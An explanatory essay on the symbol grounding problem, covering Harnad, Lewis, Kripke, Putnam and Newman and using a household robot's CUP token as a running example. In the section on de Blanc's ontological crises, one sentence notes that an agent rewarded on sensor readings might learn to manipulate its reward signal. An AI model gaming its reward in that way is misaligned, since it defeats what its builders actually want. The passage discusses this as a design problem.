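# The symbol grounding question: can representations have meaning independent of their application conditions?

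## What is the symbol grounding question?

The symbol grounding question is what connects the symbols inside a mind or a machine to the things they are about. A map of Lisbon is about Lisbon because somebody drew it to represent the city and other people read it that way. Similarly, a description of Lisbon in a computer program is about Lisbon because the program's programmers and users interpret it that way. But a person's thought about Lisbon doesn't seem to need anyone to interpret it. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about what explains this difference, and about whether a machine's symbols could ever have meaning without an interpreter.

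People have many words for things they have never encountered and couldn't identify if they did. So perhaps a symbol can have meaning even if its user could never apply it to anything. Or perhaps such words get their meaning only from other words, which their users can apply.

### Symbol systems

The classic version of the question is about one kind of machine, the symbol system. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Stevan Harnad gives eight conditions for being one. A symbol system has physical tokens with arbitrary shapes, such as scratches on paper, holes in a tape, or events in a digital computer. Explicit rules, which are themselves strings of tokens, govern how the tokens are combined and recombined, based only on the tokens' shapes. Some tokens are atomic, and others are strings of atomic tokens. The whole system must also be systematically interpretable, meaning that someone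 could assign meanings to the parts so that all the strings and steps make sense together.

These conditions exclude many systems that only seem to follow rules. A thermostat behaves as if it followed the rule "turn the furnace on below 70 degrees", but that rule isn't written anywhere inside it, and the thermostat has no parts that recombine to make other rules. Harnad points out that an observer can describe almost anything as following a rule, whereas a symbol system contains the rule as an object and operates on it.

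Such systems mattered because Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed, in their Turing Award lecture *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), that "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They meant that anything with general intelligence, including people, will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and that any such system, if it is large enough, can be organised to show general intelligence. Their standard was the human ability to behave in ways that suit one's ends and adapt to one's surroundings in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity. They presented their proposal as an empirical hypothesis, like the doctrine that all living things consist of cells, and said that it could be false.

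Newell and Simon's definition of a symbol system differs slightly from Harnad's because it has a clause about the outside world. They say that an expression *designates* an object if the system, given the expression, can either affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. This clause seems to offer an answer, though an incomplete one, to the grounding question before it had that name. A machine's behaviour may depend at once on an object, the light falling on it and the state of the lens, and the clause doesn't specify which of these the expression is about.

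A machine can manipulate symbols by their shape whether or not they mean anything. As Horst (1996) explains in *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality*, the word "formal" in "formal symbol manipulation" describes the manipulation, not the symbols. A proof in formalised geometry follows rules that don't refer to meaning, but its symbols can still be about points and lines. The definition of a symbol system therefore leaves open whether the symbols mean anything and, if they do, who or what gives them their meaning.

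### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad asked how the interpretation of a symbol system could belong to the system itself, when it seems "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He illustrated the problem with an example of his own and with John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who understands no Chinese answers messages in Chinese by following rules.

Suppose you had to learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters you looked up would lead only to more characters, never to what any of them mean. Harnad calls this version of the task difficult. People who decipher ancient scripts and secret codes do something very similar, but they can draw on a first language, experience of the world, and some idea of what an ancient culture or an enemy government was likely to write about.

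Now suppose you had to learn Chinese as a *first* language from the same dictionary, with no other language to draw on. Harnad thinks this version is impossible, and he thinks it is closer to the position of a purely symbolic model of the mind. He adds in a footnote that the task would be just as impossible with the entire body of Chinese-language literature, including computer programs.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) reasonably calls the dictionary an "intuition pump". It is hard to imagine being that learner and understanding anything. It is less obvious that a system that had mastered every relation among the characters would lack anything worth calling meaning, and much of the later dispute is about whether it would.

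The dictionary example also doesn't show that every symbol needs its own tie to the world. In *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?*, Blondin-Massé and colleagues (2008) treat a dictionary as a graph that links each word to the words in its definition. They look for a *grounding set*, a set of words that would let someone who already knows them learn all the others through definitions alone. On their account, only some symbols need information from outside the dictionary, which people get through the senses and movement or have innately.

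Defenders of symbolic models, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor, usually replied that symbols get their meaning when the system is connected to the world in the right way. Harnad answers that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem of explaining cognition. He says that if each defining word in the dictionary were already properly connected to the world, we would hardly need the entries. He proposes tying the elementary symbols to learned and innate detectors for categories of perceived things.

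Harnad also limited the problem in ways that later writers often ignore. He says that, strictly speaking, it is a problem for models of the mind, not for artificial intelligence in general. If an automated dictionary does its job, there is no reason to require that its symbols mean anything to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that Harnad's criticism applies only to symbolic programs, while Searle's also covers neural networks. Later writers have used the name for other questions. Müller (2025), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, discusses the traditional problem alongside versions by Luciano Floridi and Luc Steels, then adds his own formulation.

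### A robot with the token CUP

A household robot might keep a model of the kitchen as a list of statements, which its program updates as the robot moves about. One of the tokens in these statements is CUP. The program contains a rule that cups hold liquid, and its planner uses this rule when the owner orders coffee, searching the model for a CUP and sending the arm there to pour. The program also contains a camera test, which writes CUP beside a location in the model when the image shows an open-topped cylinder there of about the right height with a handle on the side.

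The symbol's English spelling doesn't affect what the robot does. If a programmer replaced CUP with G17 throughout the code, the robot would pour coffee exactly as before, although anyone reading its logs would be confused.

*Reference* is the relation between CUP and whatever CUP is about, which is presumably cups. *Inferential role* is the set of inferences the robot can make to and from statements containing CUP, such as inferring from "the thing on the table is a CUP" that it will hold coffee. Many philosophers think that some words, typically the theoretical terms of science, get their meaning from their inferential role. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, identifies the main puzzle for this idea, which is that nothing seems to determine which of a theory's assumptions help define a term. The same puzzle arises for the robot. If the owner adds a rule that cups belong in the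 left-hand cupboard, it is unclear whether the meaning of CUP has changed or the model just contains one more statement about cups.

The term *application conditions* has two senses that are easy to confuse. In the descriptive sense, they are the circumstances in which a system does apply a symbol. The robot's program writes CUP when a cylinder with a handle is in view and the light is good enough. In the normative sense, they are the circumstances in which applying the symbol would be *correct*, which for CUP presumably means that the thing is a cup. A pencil pot with a handle passes the camera test but isn't a cup, while a cup with its handle turned to the wall fails the test. When the program writes CUP for the pencil pot, the result is a *misrepresentation*, and a theory of meaning that doesn't allow for misrepresentation is mistaken.

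Once we know what a representation means, we can easily state its normative conditions. If CUP means cup, then CUP correctly applies to a thing if and only if that thing is a cup. But this doesn't explain what made CUP mean cup.

### Intrinsic and derived meaning

So far, people outside the robot have interpreted its symbol. The owner counts the robot's response to the pencil pot as a mistake, and the manufacturer wanted a device for finding cups. *Derived* meaning is meaning that a symbol has only because someone else interprets or intends it in a certain way. *Intrinsic* meaning is meaning that a symbol has for the system that uses it, independently of outside interpreters. Despite its name, intrinsic meaning can depend on things outside the robot, and a suitable link through the camera to real cups might be part of what makes a meaning intrinsic.

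Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, use a vending machine to illustrate derived meaning. The machine, built in the United States, enters a certain internal state when someone inserts a quarter, but some metal slugs trigger the same state. It counts as a quarter detector that sometimes errs, rather than a faultless detector of quarters-or-slugs, because of the shared intention of the people who design, own and use it. If someone ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 are indistinguishable from quarters to a standard vending machine, the same state becomes correct when a balboa triggers it and wrong when a US quarter does, although the mechanism is unchanged. Similarly, if a painter bought the robot to find the handled pots that hold their brushes, it would be right when it detected a pot and wrong when it detected a coffee cup.

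Everyone can agree about the vending machine, but not about whether anything has underived meaning. That disagreement depends partly on what "derived" means, and Horst separates two readings. On the causal reading, a symbol's meaning is derived if something else has the same meaning and that fact helps cause the symbol to have it. A sentence about Lincoln would get its meaning this way from a belief about Lincoln. This reading allows for symbols that get their meaning in other ways. Fodor held that the mind contains such symbols, and that thoughts inherit their meaning from them and words inherit theirs from thoughts. Horst replies that interpretation is the only way we know of for symbols to acquire meaning, so Fodor's side must show that there is another.

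The conceptual reading is more damaging to that side. We call food healthy because it contributes to the health of the people who eat it, though the food has no health of its own. If we call symbols meaningful in the same way, then saying that CUP means cup already makes a claim about the robot's makers and users. Explaining the meaning of thoughts by the meaning of symbols in the head would then be circular.

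Dennett, by contrast, holds that our own states, like the vending machine's, have no original, underived meaning. Adams and Aizawa (2006), in *Defending Non-Derived Content*, argue that his discussion doesn't establish this about the contents of thoughts. The contrast on which Harnad's question rests is therefore in dispute. If Dennett is right, no symbols have the kind of meaning Harnad was looking for.

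### Three claims of independence

To say that a meaning is "independent of application conditions" can be to make any of three claims, and they need separate treatment.

The mildest claim is that **a symbol can mean something even if a given system never applies it**. The robot could have a token TEAPOT, with rules stating that teapots hold tea and have spouts, but no camera test for teapots. The program would then never write TEAPOT beside anything in the kitchen, so in this robot TEAPOT would have no application conditions in the descriptive sense. It might still get a meaning from other tokens that do have a test, as words outside a grounding set do, or from people who can recognize teapots. The claim is therefore compatible with meaning depending on application conditions, since the relevant ones may belong to those other tokens or people.

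Another claim is that **a symbol can mean something even if its user's beliefs are false**. Suppose somebody has drilled a hole in the bottom of every cup in the house. The rule that cups hold liquid is now false of those cups, but it can be false of them only if CUP is still about cups. Other cases are harder. Harnad, borrowing an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, imagines that people first gave the name "gold" to fool's gold and had never handled anything else. He thinks they could still come to identify real gold, and that "gold" would have been the right word all along for what they were trying to pick out. But he adds that the features they had relied on were a close enough approximation to ground the word. Dennett and Haugeland observe that a belief can apparently be about phlogiston, even though phlogiston doesn't exist.

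The strongest claim is that **a symbol can have meaning even if nothing determines when it applies**. Without the camera test, the owner, the manufacturer's intentions, the robot's history and any neighbours who might correct it, CUP lacks application conditions in both senses. The program never writes it in response to anything, and no fact makes one use of it right and another wrong. CUP still has its inferential role because the program's rules still run, so someone who counts inferential role as a kind of meaning can say that CUP keeps some meaning. Harnad uses his example of someone trying to learn a first language from a dictionary to argue that it has none of its own.

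The three questions may have different answers, and on Harnad's view they do. He allows that a word can be grounded entirely through other words, and that "gold" would keep its meaning despite a great deal of error, but he holds that a system with no grounding anywhere has only the meanings we read into it. An argument for one claim can be mistaken for an argument for another. For example, the chemists who believed in phlogiston were wrong about what happens when things burn, but they had seen fires, so their case doesn't show that a word can have meaning without any grounding.

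## What happens to a symbol when the model that defines it is wrong?

Many eighteenth-century chemists thought that combustible things contain a substance, phlogiston, and give it off as they burn. No such substance exists, so if "phlogiston" just means "the substance that combustible things contain and give off as they burn", the word refers to nothing.

If a symbol gets its meaning from its role in a model, an error in the model could leave the symbol referring to nothing, and most models are wrong about something. Suppose a robot's symbol CUP means "the kind of thing that holds liquid, has a handle and belongs in the left-hand cupboard". If the owner moves the cups to the right-hand cupboard, CUP surely still refers to cups. But it isn't obvious how to explain this without also having to say that "phlogiston" refers to something.

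### Defining a term by its role

David Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, gave a general method for defining a term by its role. He divides a theory's vocabulary into new terms the theory introduces and old terms people already understood. The old terms don't have to describe observations, and it doesn't matter how people came to understand them.

Lewis's later paper *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972) illustrates the idea with a detective who tells a story about three people, X, Y and Z. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, then those three *realise* the detective's theory. If it isn't true of any other three people, they realise it uniquely, and we can conclude that X is Plum.

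For a theory with one new term, τ, the method starts by writing the whole theory as a single sentence, T[τ]. Replacing τ with a variable gives T[x], a condition that any given thing either meets or doesn't. The claim that something meets it, ∃x T[x], is the theory's *Ramsey sentence*. Frank Ramsey had observed that this sentence has all the consequences of the original theory that we can state in the old terms. Lewis then defines τ as the one thing that meets the condition:

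τ = ιy ∀x (T[x] ↔ x = y)

The symbol ι means "the", so the formula reads "τ is the y such that, for every x, x meets the condition if and only if x is y". If a theory introduces several terms, Lewis defines them together:

τ₁ = ιy₁ ∃y₂ … ∃yₙ ∀x₁ … ∀xₙ (T[x₁ … xₙ] ↔ (x₁ = y₁ & … & xₙ = yₙ))

Here τ₁ names the first item in the only list of n things that fits the theory, τ₂ names the second item, and so on. The new terms can therefore depend on each other without making the definitions circular. They can't depend *only* on each other, though. The old terms have to mean something already, and someone learning a first language from Harnad's Chinese–Chinese dictionary has no old terms. (A theory stated without any would also fit far too many worlds.)

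### Neptune, Vulcan and phlogiston

The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used the same kind of reasoning to posit two planets. Uranus wasn't moving quite as Newton's theory predicted, so he inferred that an unknown planet farther out was pulling on it and calculated its position. In 1846 astronomers looked there and found Neptune. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the predictions, and in 1859 Le Verrier suggested that there was unseen matter closer to the sun, perhaps another planet. Astronomers called this planet Vulcan and searched for it for decades, but it doesn't exist. Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit without it.

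Lewis's method gives the two names definitions of the same form. "Neptune" names the planet beyond Uranus whose pull explains the irregularities in Uranus's motion, and "Vulcan" names the planet inside Mercury's orbit whose pull explains the irregularities in Mercury's. Exactly one thing fits the definition of "Neptune", and nothing fits that of "Vulcan". Someone who had read only Le Verrier's calculations could have understood both names equally well without knowing whether either referred to anything.

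Lewis agrees that "Vulcan" would have a meaning. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had objected that a related proposal by Rudolf Carnap would leave theories with false predictions uninterpreted, when we would ordinarily just call them wrong. Lewis answers that the terms of such a theory are "not senseless, just denotationless". He identifies a term's sense with what it would name in each possible world. "Vulcan" names nothing in our world, but it names a planet in a world where Le Verrier was right about Mercury, so it has as much sense as "Santa Claus". A symbol defined by a false theory can therefore fail to refer and still have a meaning, provided that the old words in its definition keep theirs.

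Lewis treats "phlogiston" in the same way. He considers whether we might instead say that phlogiston is something we have no hope of identifying, and rejects this because plainly no one says it.

Neptune shows why the method must allow for some error. Le Verrier calculated that the planet was considerably farther from the sun than it is. If that distance is part of the definition of "Neptune", the planet doesn't satisfy it, and the name, like "Vulcan", refers to nothing. Lewis says that we might let the terms of a slightly false theory name whatever comes nearest to realising it, if it comes near enough. One way to do this is to find a weaker theory, T′, that the near-realiser does satisfy, and to count T′ as the theory that introduced the term. The distance is then a separate, false claim about Neptune.

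This is clearly the right verdict about Neptune. But Lewis doesn't say how closely something must fit the original theory for its terms to refer, and a weak enough T′ will give almost any term a referent. If we weaken the phlogiston theory to "there is a substance whose movement between things and the air explains burning", then "phlogiston" refers to oxygen. We could rule this out by insisting that the direction of movement is essential to phlogiston while the distance isn't essential to Neptune. But that brings back Papineau's puzzle about which assumptions belong in a definition.

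A harder case from phlogiston theory is "dephlogisticated air", Joseph Priestley's name for the gas we call oxygen. Taken literally, the term means air with its phlogiston removed, which describes nothing, since air never contained phlogiston. But Priestley collected the gas and breathed it, and it would be odd to say that his reports of how it felt were about nothing. So what a term refers to can't depend only on its role in a theory.

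### When every belief is part of the definition

If nothing decides which assumptions define a term, perhaps they all do. This is roughly *meaning holism*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) defines as the view that the meanings of our terms are so interdependent that changing any one changes all the rest. A common argument for it is that some of the inferences people make with a word are part of its meaning, and if some are, all are, because there is no principled way to exclude the others. Each inference also involves other words, which have inferences of their own, so the meaning of "squirrel" ends up depending on the meanings of "koala" and "Australia".

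On this view, any change of belief changes every meaning. If I used to think dogs are good pets and now think they aren't, I haven't rejected my earlier claim, because "dogs" and "pets" no longer mean what they did. For the same reason, two people can't disagree about dogs. A robot that replaced "the CUP is on the table" with "the CUP is not on the table" wouldn't be correcting its model, because the new statement would be in a slightly different language. The 2024 paper *Meaning holism and indeterminacy of reference in ontologies* raises the issue for formal ontologies, the structured vocabularies that let software systems exchange data. These vocabularies are useful only if a term can have the same meaning in several systems.

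Block (1998), in *Holism*, lists three replies holists have made. They can accept that changing a meaning and changing a belief are the same thing, which few people want to do. They can talk about similar meanings instead of identical ones. Or they can split meaning into two factors, so that a word's inferential role changes with our beliefs while its reference stays the same.

The appeal to similarity is natural but hard to spell out. If we say that two people mean similar things by "cat" because they both believe that cats are mammals and make good pets, we assume that they mean the same by "mammal" and "pet", which a holist has to deny. The two-factor view avoids this by using reference to say which beliefs they share. It then has to explain why a particular inferential role goes with a particular reference. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked why a word couldn't have the inferential role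 of "water" and refer to the number four.

The more promising reply is that a word's meaning can depend on all our beliefs without changing whenever one of them does. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Meaning Holism* give the example of "mug" referring to whatever set of objects makes most of my beliefs about mugs true. If I change my mind about whether my favourite mug is in the kitchen or the study, "mug" will almost certainly still refer to the same set. Similarly, an election result depends on all the votes but rarely changes because one voter does. The same reply applies to the robot's cupboard rule. The rule helps determine what CUP refers to, but cups fit the rest of the robot's model so much better than anything else does that CUP still refers to them.

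I think this reply blocks the inference from "every belief counts" to "every change of belief changes the meaning", at least for reference. But it leaves open how many beliefs have to be true and which of them matter most. It also relies on the assumption that a symbol refers to whatever best fits its users' beliefs, which Kripke rejected.

### Kripke's argument and the causal theory

In his 1970 lectures, published as *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke describes a theory on which a name's reference depends on the speaker's beliefs about the person named. Some beliefs may carry more weight than others. If a weighted majority of them are true of exactly one person, the name refers to that person. Otherwise, it refers to nobody.

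Kripke objects that a name can refer to someone even if nearly everything people believe about them is false. He says biblical scholars generally hold that Jonah was a real prophet but that the story about him is legend, including his preaching in Nineveh and the big fish. Being a Hebrew prophet is not enough to identify him. If a name refers to whoever fits most of the beliefs associated with it, "Jonah" should refer to nobody, yet the scholars seem to make sense when they say that Jonah existed and did none of these things.

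His best-known case goes further, because the beliefs in it are true of someone, but of the wrong person. Many people know only one thing about Kurt Gödel, which is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man called Schmidt actually did the work and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. The handout *Kripke against descriptivism* sets out the argument in three steps:

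1. If the voting theory is right, then in this story people who say "Gödel" have been referring to Schmidt all along.
2. But in this story they have been referring to Gödel.
3. So the voting theory is wrong.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion depends on the second step, and Kripke's only support for that step is that it seems true. It seems true to me as well. The people in the story have a false belief about Gödel, not a true belief about Schmidt. This is a particular problem for the good-enough reply, because Schmidt perfectly realises what they believe about "Gödel" and the name still doesn't refer to him.

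A defender of the voting theory might add the belief that Gödel is the man called "Gödel". Kripke replies that a description used to explain a name's reference must not depend on that reference. If I decide to use "Glunk" for the man I call "Glunk", I haven't picked anyone out. A robot would have the same problem if its only rule for CUP were that cups are the things it labels CUP.

Kripke and Keith Donnellan proposed an alternative, the *causal theory of reference*. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998), the theory holds that a name refers to whatever has the right causal link to it, and speakers don't need to know any description that identifies the bearer. Someone names a thing, other people learn the name from them, and each later speaker refers to the same thing by using the name as they received it. The chain for "Gödel" goes back to Gödel, so people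 who use the name refer to him even if their beliefs about the theorem are false. If we extend the theory to the robot, CUP might refer to cups because the robot's programmers built the camera test from examples of cups. It would still refer to them even if every rule about cups in the program were false.

Kripke's causal account better explains how names survive mistakes, and it is partly compatible with Lewis's. Lewis's old terms can be any words we already understand, including causal ones, so a Lewis-style definition could mention the person from whom our use of the name descends. Kripke's cases show that the rest of our beliefs can't be relied on to identify that person.

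### Which thing, and which kind of thing?

The causal theory makes reference hard to lose, but Gareth Evans pointed out that it can also make reference too hard to change. *Proper name change* (Sattig, 1998) explains his example of "Madagascar", which was originally the name of part of the African mainland. Marco Polo applied it to the island, thinking that he was following local usage. A causal chain links our use of the name to his, and his to the mainland. So on Kripke's picture, "Madagascar" should still be the name of part of the mainland, and modern atlases are wrong to use it for the island.

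Nobody believes that "Madagascar" still names part of the African mainland. *Madagascar revisited* (2014) suggests that the decisive shift happened in the sixteenth century, long after Marco Polo, but the name still shifted, so the later date doesn't help the causal theory. The same paper explains the difference from the Gödel case by distinguishing beliefs and intentions about a particular thing from those about whatever fits a description. That seems to be the right place to look. Sailors had contact with the island itself and used "Madagascar" to mean *that island*, while people who say "Gödel" usually know of Schmidt only as whoever proved the theorem. If this is right, later contact with a thing can outweigh the original naming, and a causal theory has to include an account of when it does.

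Words that name kinds of things raise a further problem for the causal theory. Suppose somebody points at a tabby and says "that's a cat". The tabby is also a mammal, a pet and an animal, and the speaker is in causal contact with all of these at once. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the speaker seems to need some beliefs about what sort of thing they are naming. But then the word's reference depends on other words or concepts, and the causal theory loses some of its independence from the speaker's model of the world.

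If Le Verrier had used "Vulcan" for *whatever* makes Mercury deviate from its predicted orbit, he would have been referring to an effect of curved spacetime. If "phlogiston" had named whatever is responsible for burning, it would plausibly have named oxygen. Neither term refers, because Le Verrier meant a planet and chemists meant a substance that burning things give off. So causal contact alone doesn't settle what a symbol is about. Some of the model also has to be right about what kind of thing is there, and the causal theory doesn't specify how much.

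### An agent that discards its model

An agent whose goal is stated in terms of a wrong model has to settle whether those terms refer to anything, because it has to decide what to do, whereas a historian of science can leave that question open for a term like "dephlogisticated air". In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Although the new model is better, the agent has no way to evaluate the states in it.

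One possible solution is to define the goal only in terms of the agent's sensor readings, such as a reward signal, because the set of possible readings stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the agent's builders want certain things to happen in the world. The signal is only a proxy for those things, and the agent might learn to manipulate it.

De Blanc's own proposal is to translate states of the new model into states of the old one. The goal is a function U that scores each state of the old model. He looks for a map, φ, that takes each new state to an old state, or to several old states with some probability of each. The agent can then score a new state by translating it into the old model and applying U. The choice of φ depends only on the structure of the two models and not on the names of their states, just as it made no difference to the robot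 whether a symbol was CUP or G17.

De Blanc works this out for simple models with a finite number of hidden states. In each step the agent acts, the state changes, and the sensors report something that depends on the new state. A good translation should let either model stand in for the other. Suppose you take a state in the new model, translate it into the old one, work out there what moving left would do, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. This requires a second map from old states to new ones, which de Blanc writes as φ⁻¹ although it needn't be a true inverse. He chooses both maps to minimise

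Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ are the tables of where action x leads in the old and new models, and A₀ and A₁ are the tables of what the sensors report in each state. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, summed over the columns of the tables. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra φ⁻¹ and φ in the sensor terms, but those matrices can't be multiplied together, and de Blanc's text describes the version above.)

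His example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program searched for good maps from random starting points, and the best result of ten runs was this φ, rounded here to two decimal places:

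| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The end squares of the old model match the end squares of the new model, and the new middle square is treated as half old square 2 and half old square 3. The agent's goal now gives a score of 1 to the right-hand square and 0 to the others, which is the intuitive answer.

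It is also an easy case, because the right end has its own sensor report in both models, and de Blanc assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay fixed while everything else changes. So the goal survives partly because the agent can still recognise the place by the same signal. If the goal had been to stand on old square 3, the agent would go to new square 4. That translation is correct if the programmer chose square 3 because it was next to the right end, but not if they chose it because it was two steps from the left end. Both descriptions picked out the same square in the old model, so neither that model nor the goal indicates which one mattered.

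De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, says it isn't computationally tractable for large models, and leaves open what to do if the sensors themselves change. The search also found several local optima, so different runs can end with different translations. Another limitation, which he doesn't discuss, is that φ has to map every new state somewhere in the old model. Under Lewis's definition, a term can turn out to refer to nothing, but de Blanc's procedure would still give an agent built to collect phlogiston some translated goal, however poor the fit. One could stop when the remaining mismatch is large, but that requires a threshold, which he doesn't give.

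### Armstrong's imperfect features

Armstrong (2020), in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, treats grounding as the practical problem of working out what another agent's symbols track. He imagines a detailed encyclopaedia written in Linear A, a Minoan script that nobody can read. A short text in both Linear A and English would let us decipher all of it, because the encyclopaedia's author had already connected the symbols to the same world as ours. No short key would work for a book of random characters, because the key itself would have to contain nearly all the information about the world.

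Armstrong first describes the connection as a map from features of the world to an agent's symbols. He then drops the assumption that the world has well-defined features. An agent can use the feature "human being" even though nobody can define human beings unambiguously in terms of physics, as long as another agent understands roughly what it means. So he replaces the world with a second agent, B, which tries to interpret the symbols of the first, A. B counts one of A's symbols as perfectly grounded if one of B's own features matches B's estimate of that symbol, whatever B has observed.

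Armstrong thinks this standard is too strict for ordinary use. If A's symbol stands for the number of people in a room, B should trust it when A is in the room and B isn't, but not when their positions are reversed. Bad lighting or a convincing humanoid robot might also mislead A. Armstrong therefore asks what A's symbols are grounded as, and in what contexts, rather than whether they are grounded. We could then say that the household robot's CUP tracks cups in good light and cylinders with handles otherwise, without needing a perfect definition of a cup.

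Armstrong gives up any standard beyond B. He accepts that B could be completely wrong about A's internal workings and still find A's symbols grounded. If A feels fear and disgust together only when it is cold, B can treat the combination as a symbol for cold and predict the temperature from it, although A has no such symbol. B could also be wrong about the world. Two chemists who believed in phlogiston could agree on when something was giving it off, and each could find the other's word well grounded. Armstrong takes the grounding of B's own features for granted, so his account can't show that the chemists' word refers to nothing.

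It also leaves open what A's symbols mean in cases that A hasn't met. Armstrong considers an agent that has only ever seen white rabbits and calls them "gavagai". The word may mean "white rabbit", or it may mean "rabbit" and the agent also believes that all rabbits are white. He says the agent would act and think much the same either way, at least in familiar circumstances. But if its goal is to feed every gavagai, it will have to decide whether to feed a brown rabbit when it meets one, and its past use of the word doesn't settle that.

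## Can the structure of a model fix what its symbols are about?

Nothing fits the theory that defines "phlogiston", so the word refers to nothing. A symbol can also fail because too many things fit. A mild case is "gavagai", which might have meant "rabbit" or "white rabbit". Armstrong borrowed the word from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Hilary Putnam argued in the late 1970s and early 1980s that every model has this problem in an extreme form. If you take a true model with a symbol for cats, reinterpret that symbol as being about cherries, and adjust the other symbols to match, every sentence in the model will still be true.

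### Putnam's permutation argument

Suppose the household robot's model covers only three objects: a cat called Tibbles, a mat and a cherry. Tibbles is on the mat, and nothing else is on anything. The model uses the tokens CAT, MAT and ON, along with the logical words "not", "and", "or", "every", "some" and "is identical to".

Now shuffle the objects. Send Tibbles to the cherry, the mat to Tibbles and the cherry to the mat. This is a *permutation*, meaning that each object goes to exactly one object and no two go to the same one. Call it π, so that π(Tibbles) is the cherry. The new interpretation moves every token along with the objects:

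| Token | Original interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| CAT | Tibbles | the cherry |
| MAT | the mat | Tibbles |
| ON | Tibbles to the mat | the cherry to Tibbles |

The new ON holds between two things when the object that π sends to the first is on the object that π sends to the second. So the cherry bears this relation to Tibbles, because Tibbles is on the mat.

"Some CAT is ON some MAT" is true on both interpretations. "Everything is a CAT or a MAT" is false on both, originally because of the cherry and now because of the mat. To prove that every other sentence keeps its truth value too, start with the simplest formulas and build up:

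1. By construction, "x is a CAT" is true of an object a on the original interpretation if and only if it is true of π(a) on the permuted one, and likewise for MAT. "x is ON y" is true of a and b originally if and only if it is true of π(a) and π(b) on the permuted interpretation. The same holds for "x is identical to y", because π never sends two objects to one.
2. The truth of a formula built with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth of its parts. If the parts match in this way, so does the whole.
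3. "Some" and "every" range over all the objects. As a runs through the three objects, π(a) runs through the same three in a different order. So a formula is true of some object originally if and only if it is true of some object on the permuted interpretation, and likewise for every object.

The proof works for a model of any size. Three objects have six permutations, one of which leaves everything in place, so this model has five rival interpretations.

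Watching the kitchen doesn't settle which interpretation is correct. If Tibbles gets off the mat, the robot deletes "Some CAT is ON some MAT", and this is correct on either interpretation, because the new ON stops holding between the cherry and Tibbles at the same moment. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam gives a version that keeps the ordinary meaning of "on". Where some cat is on some mat and some cherry is on some tree, "cat\*" applies to cherries and "mat\*" applies to trees. Where some cat is on some mat but no cherry is on a tree, they apply to cats and mats. In all other situations, they apply to things that are never on each other. "A cat\* is on a mat\*" is then true in exactly the same possible situations as "A cat is on a mat".

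Putnam thought it absurd that we might be talking about cherries. According to the summary in PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument*, he treated such radical indeterminacy as a consequence of metaphysical realism, roughly the view that even a theory that passed every possible test might be false. The permutation is still a problem for anyone who thinks a symbol's relations to other symbols determine what it is about, because those relations are the same on all six interpretations.

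### Newman's objection

A permutation leaves false sentences false, but the mathematician Max Newman had already described a way to make them true. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), he replied to Bertrand Russell's claim that we know only the *structure* of the unperceived world. To explain structure, Newman imagined a map of who knows whom in a group of people. The dots on the map correspond one to one with the people, and a line joins two dots exactly when the corresponding people are acquainted. This is enough for the map and the group to have the same structure, even if they are alike in no other way.

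On Russell's view, we know only that some relation R gives the external world a certain structure, W. Newman objects that this is true of any collection with the right number of things in it. If we draw W as dots and lines and assign a different thing to each dot, in any way we like, we can define R as the relation that holds between two things exactly when a line joins their dots. R then has the structure W. Russell's claim therefore rules out only a world with the wrong number of things.

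Newman argues that it achieves little to exclude relations like this R as "fictitious", meaning that they are only lists of pairs, because a real relation can pick out the same pairs. Suppose there are four events, called a, α, β and γ, and W requires a to be related to each of the others and the others to be unrelated to one another. The real but trivial relation "has a name from a different alphabet" meets this requirement. To rule out such relations, Russell would have to say that R is *important*, and Newman thinks it absurd to make importance a basic quality of the world. He concludes that we can know more about unperceived events than their number only if we already know what some relation between them is, such as being causally next to each other.

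The robot's model has the same weakness. Suppose Tibbles is lying beside the mat but the model still contains "Some CAT is ON some MAT". If ON can stand for any relation, it can stand for being beside, which makes the sentence true. If the robot's tokens meant whatever made its model true, the robot would almost never be wrong.

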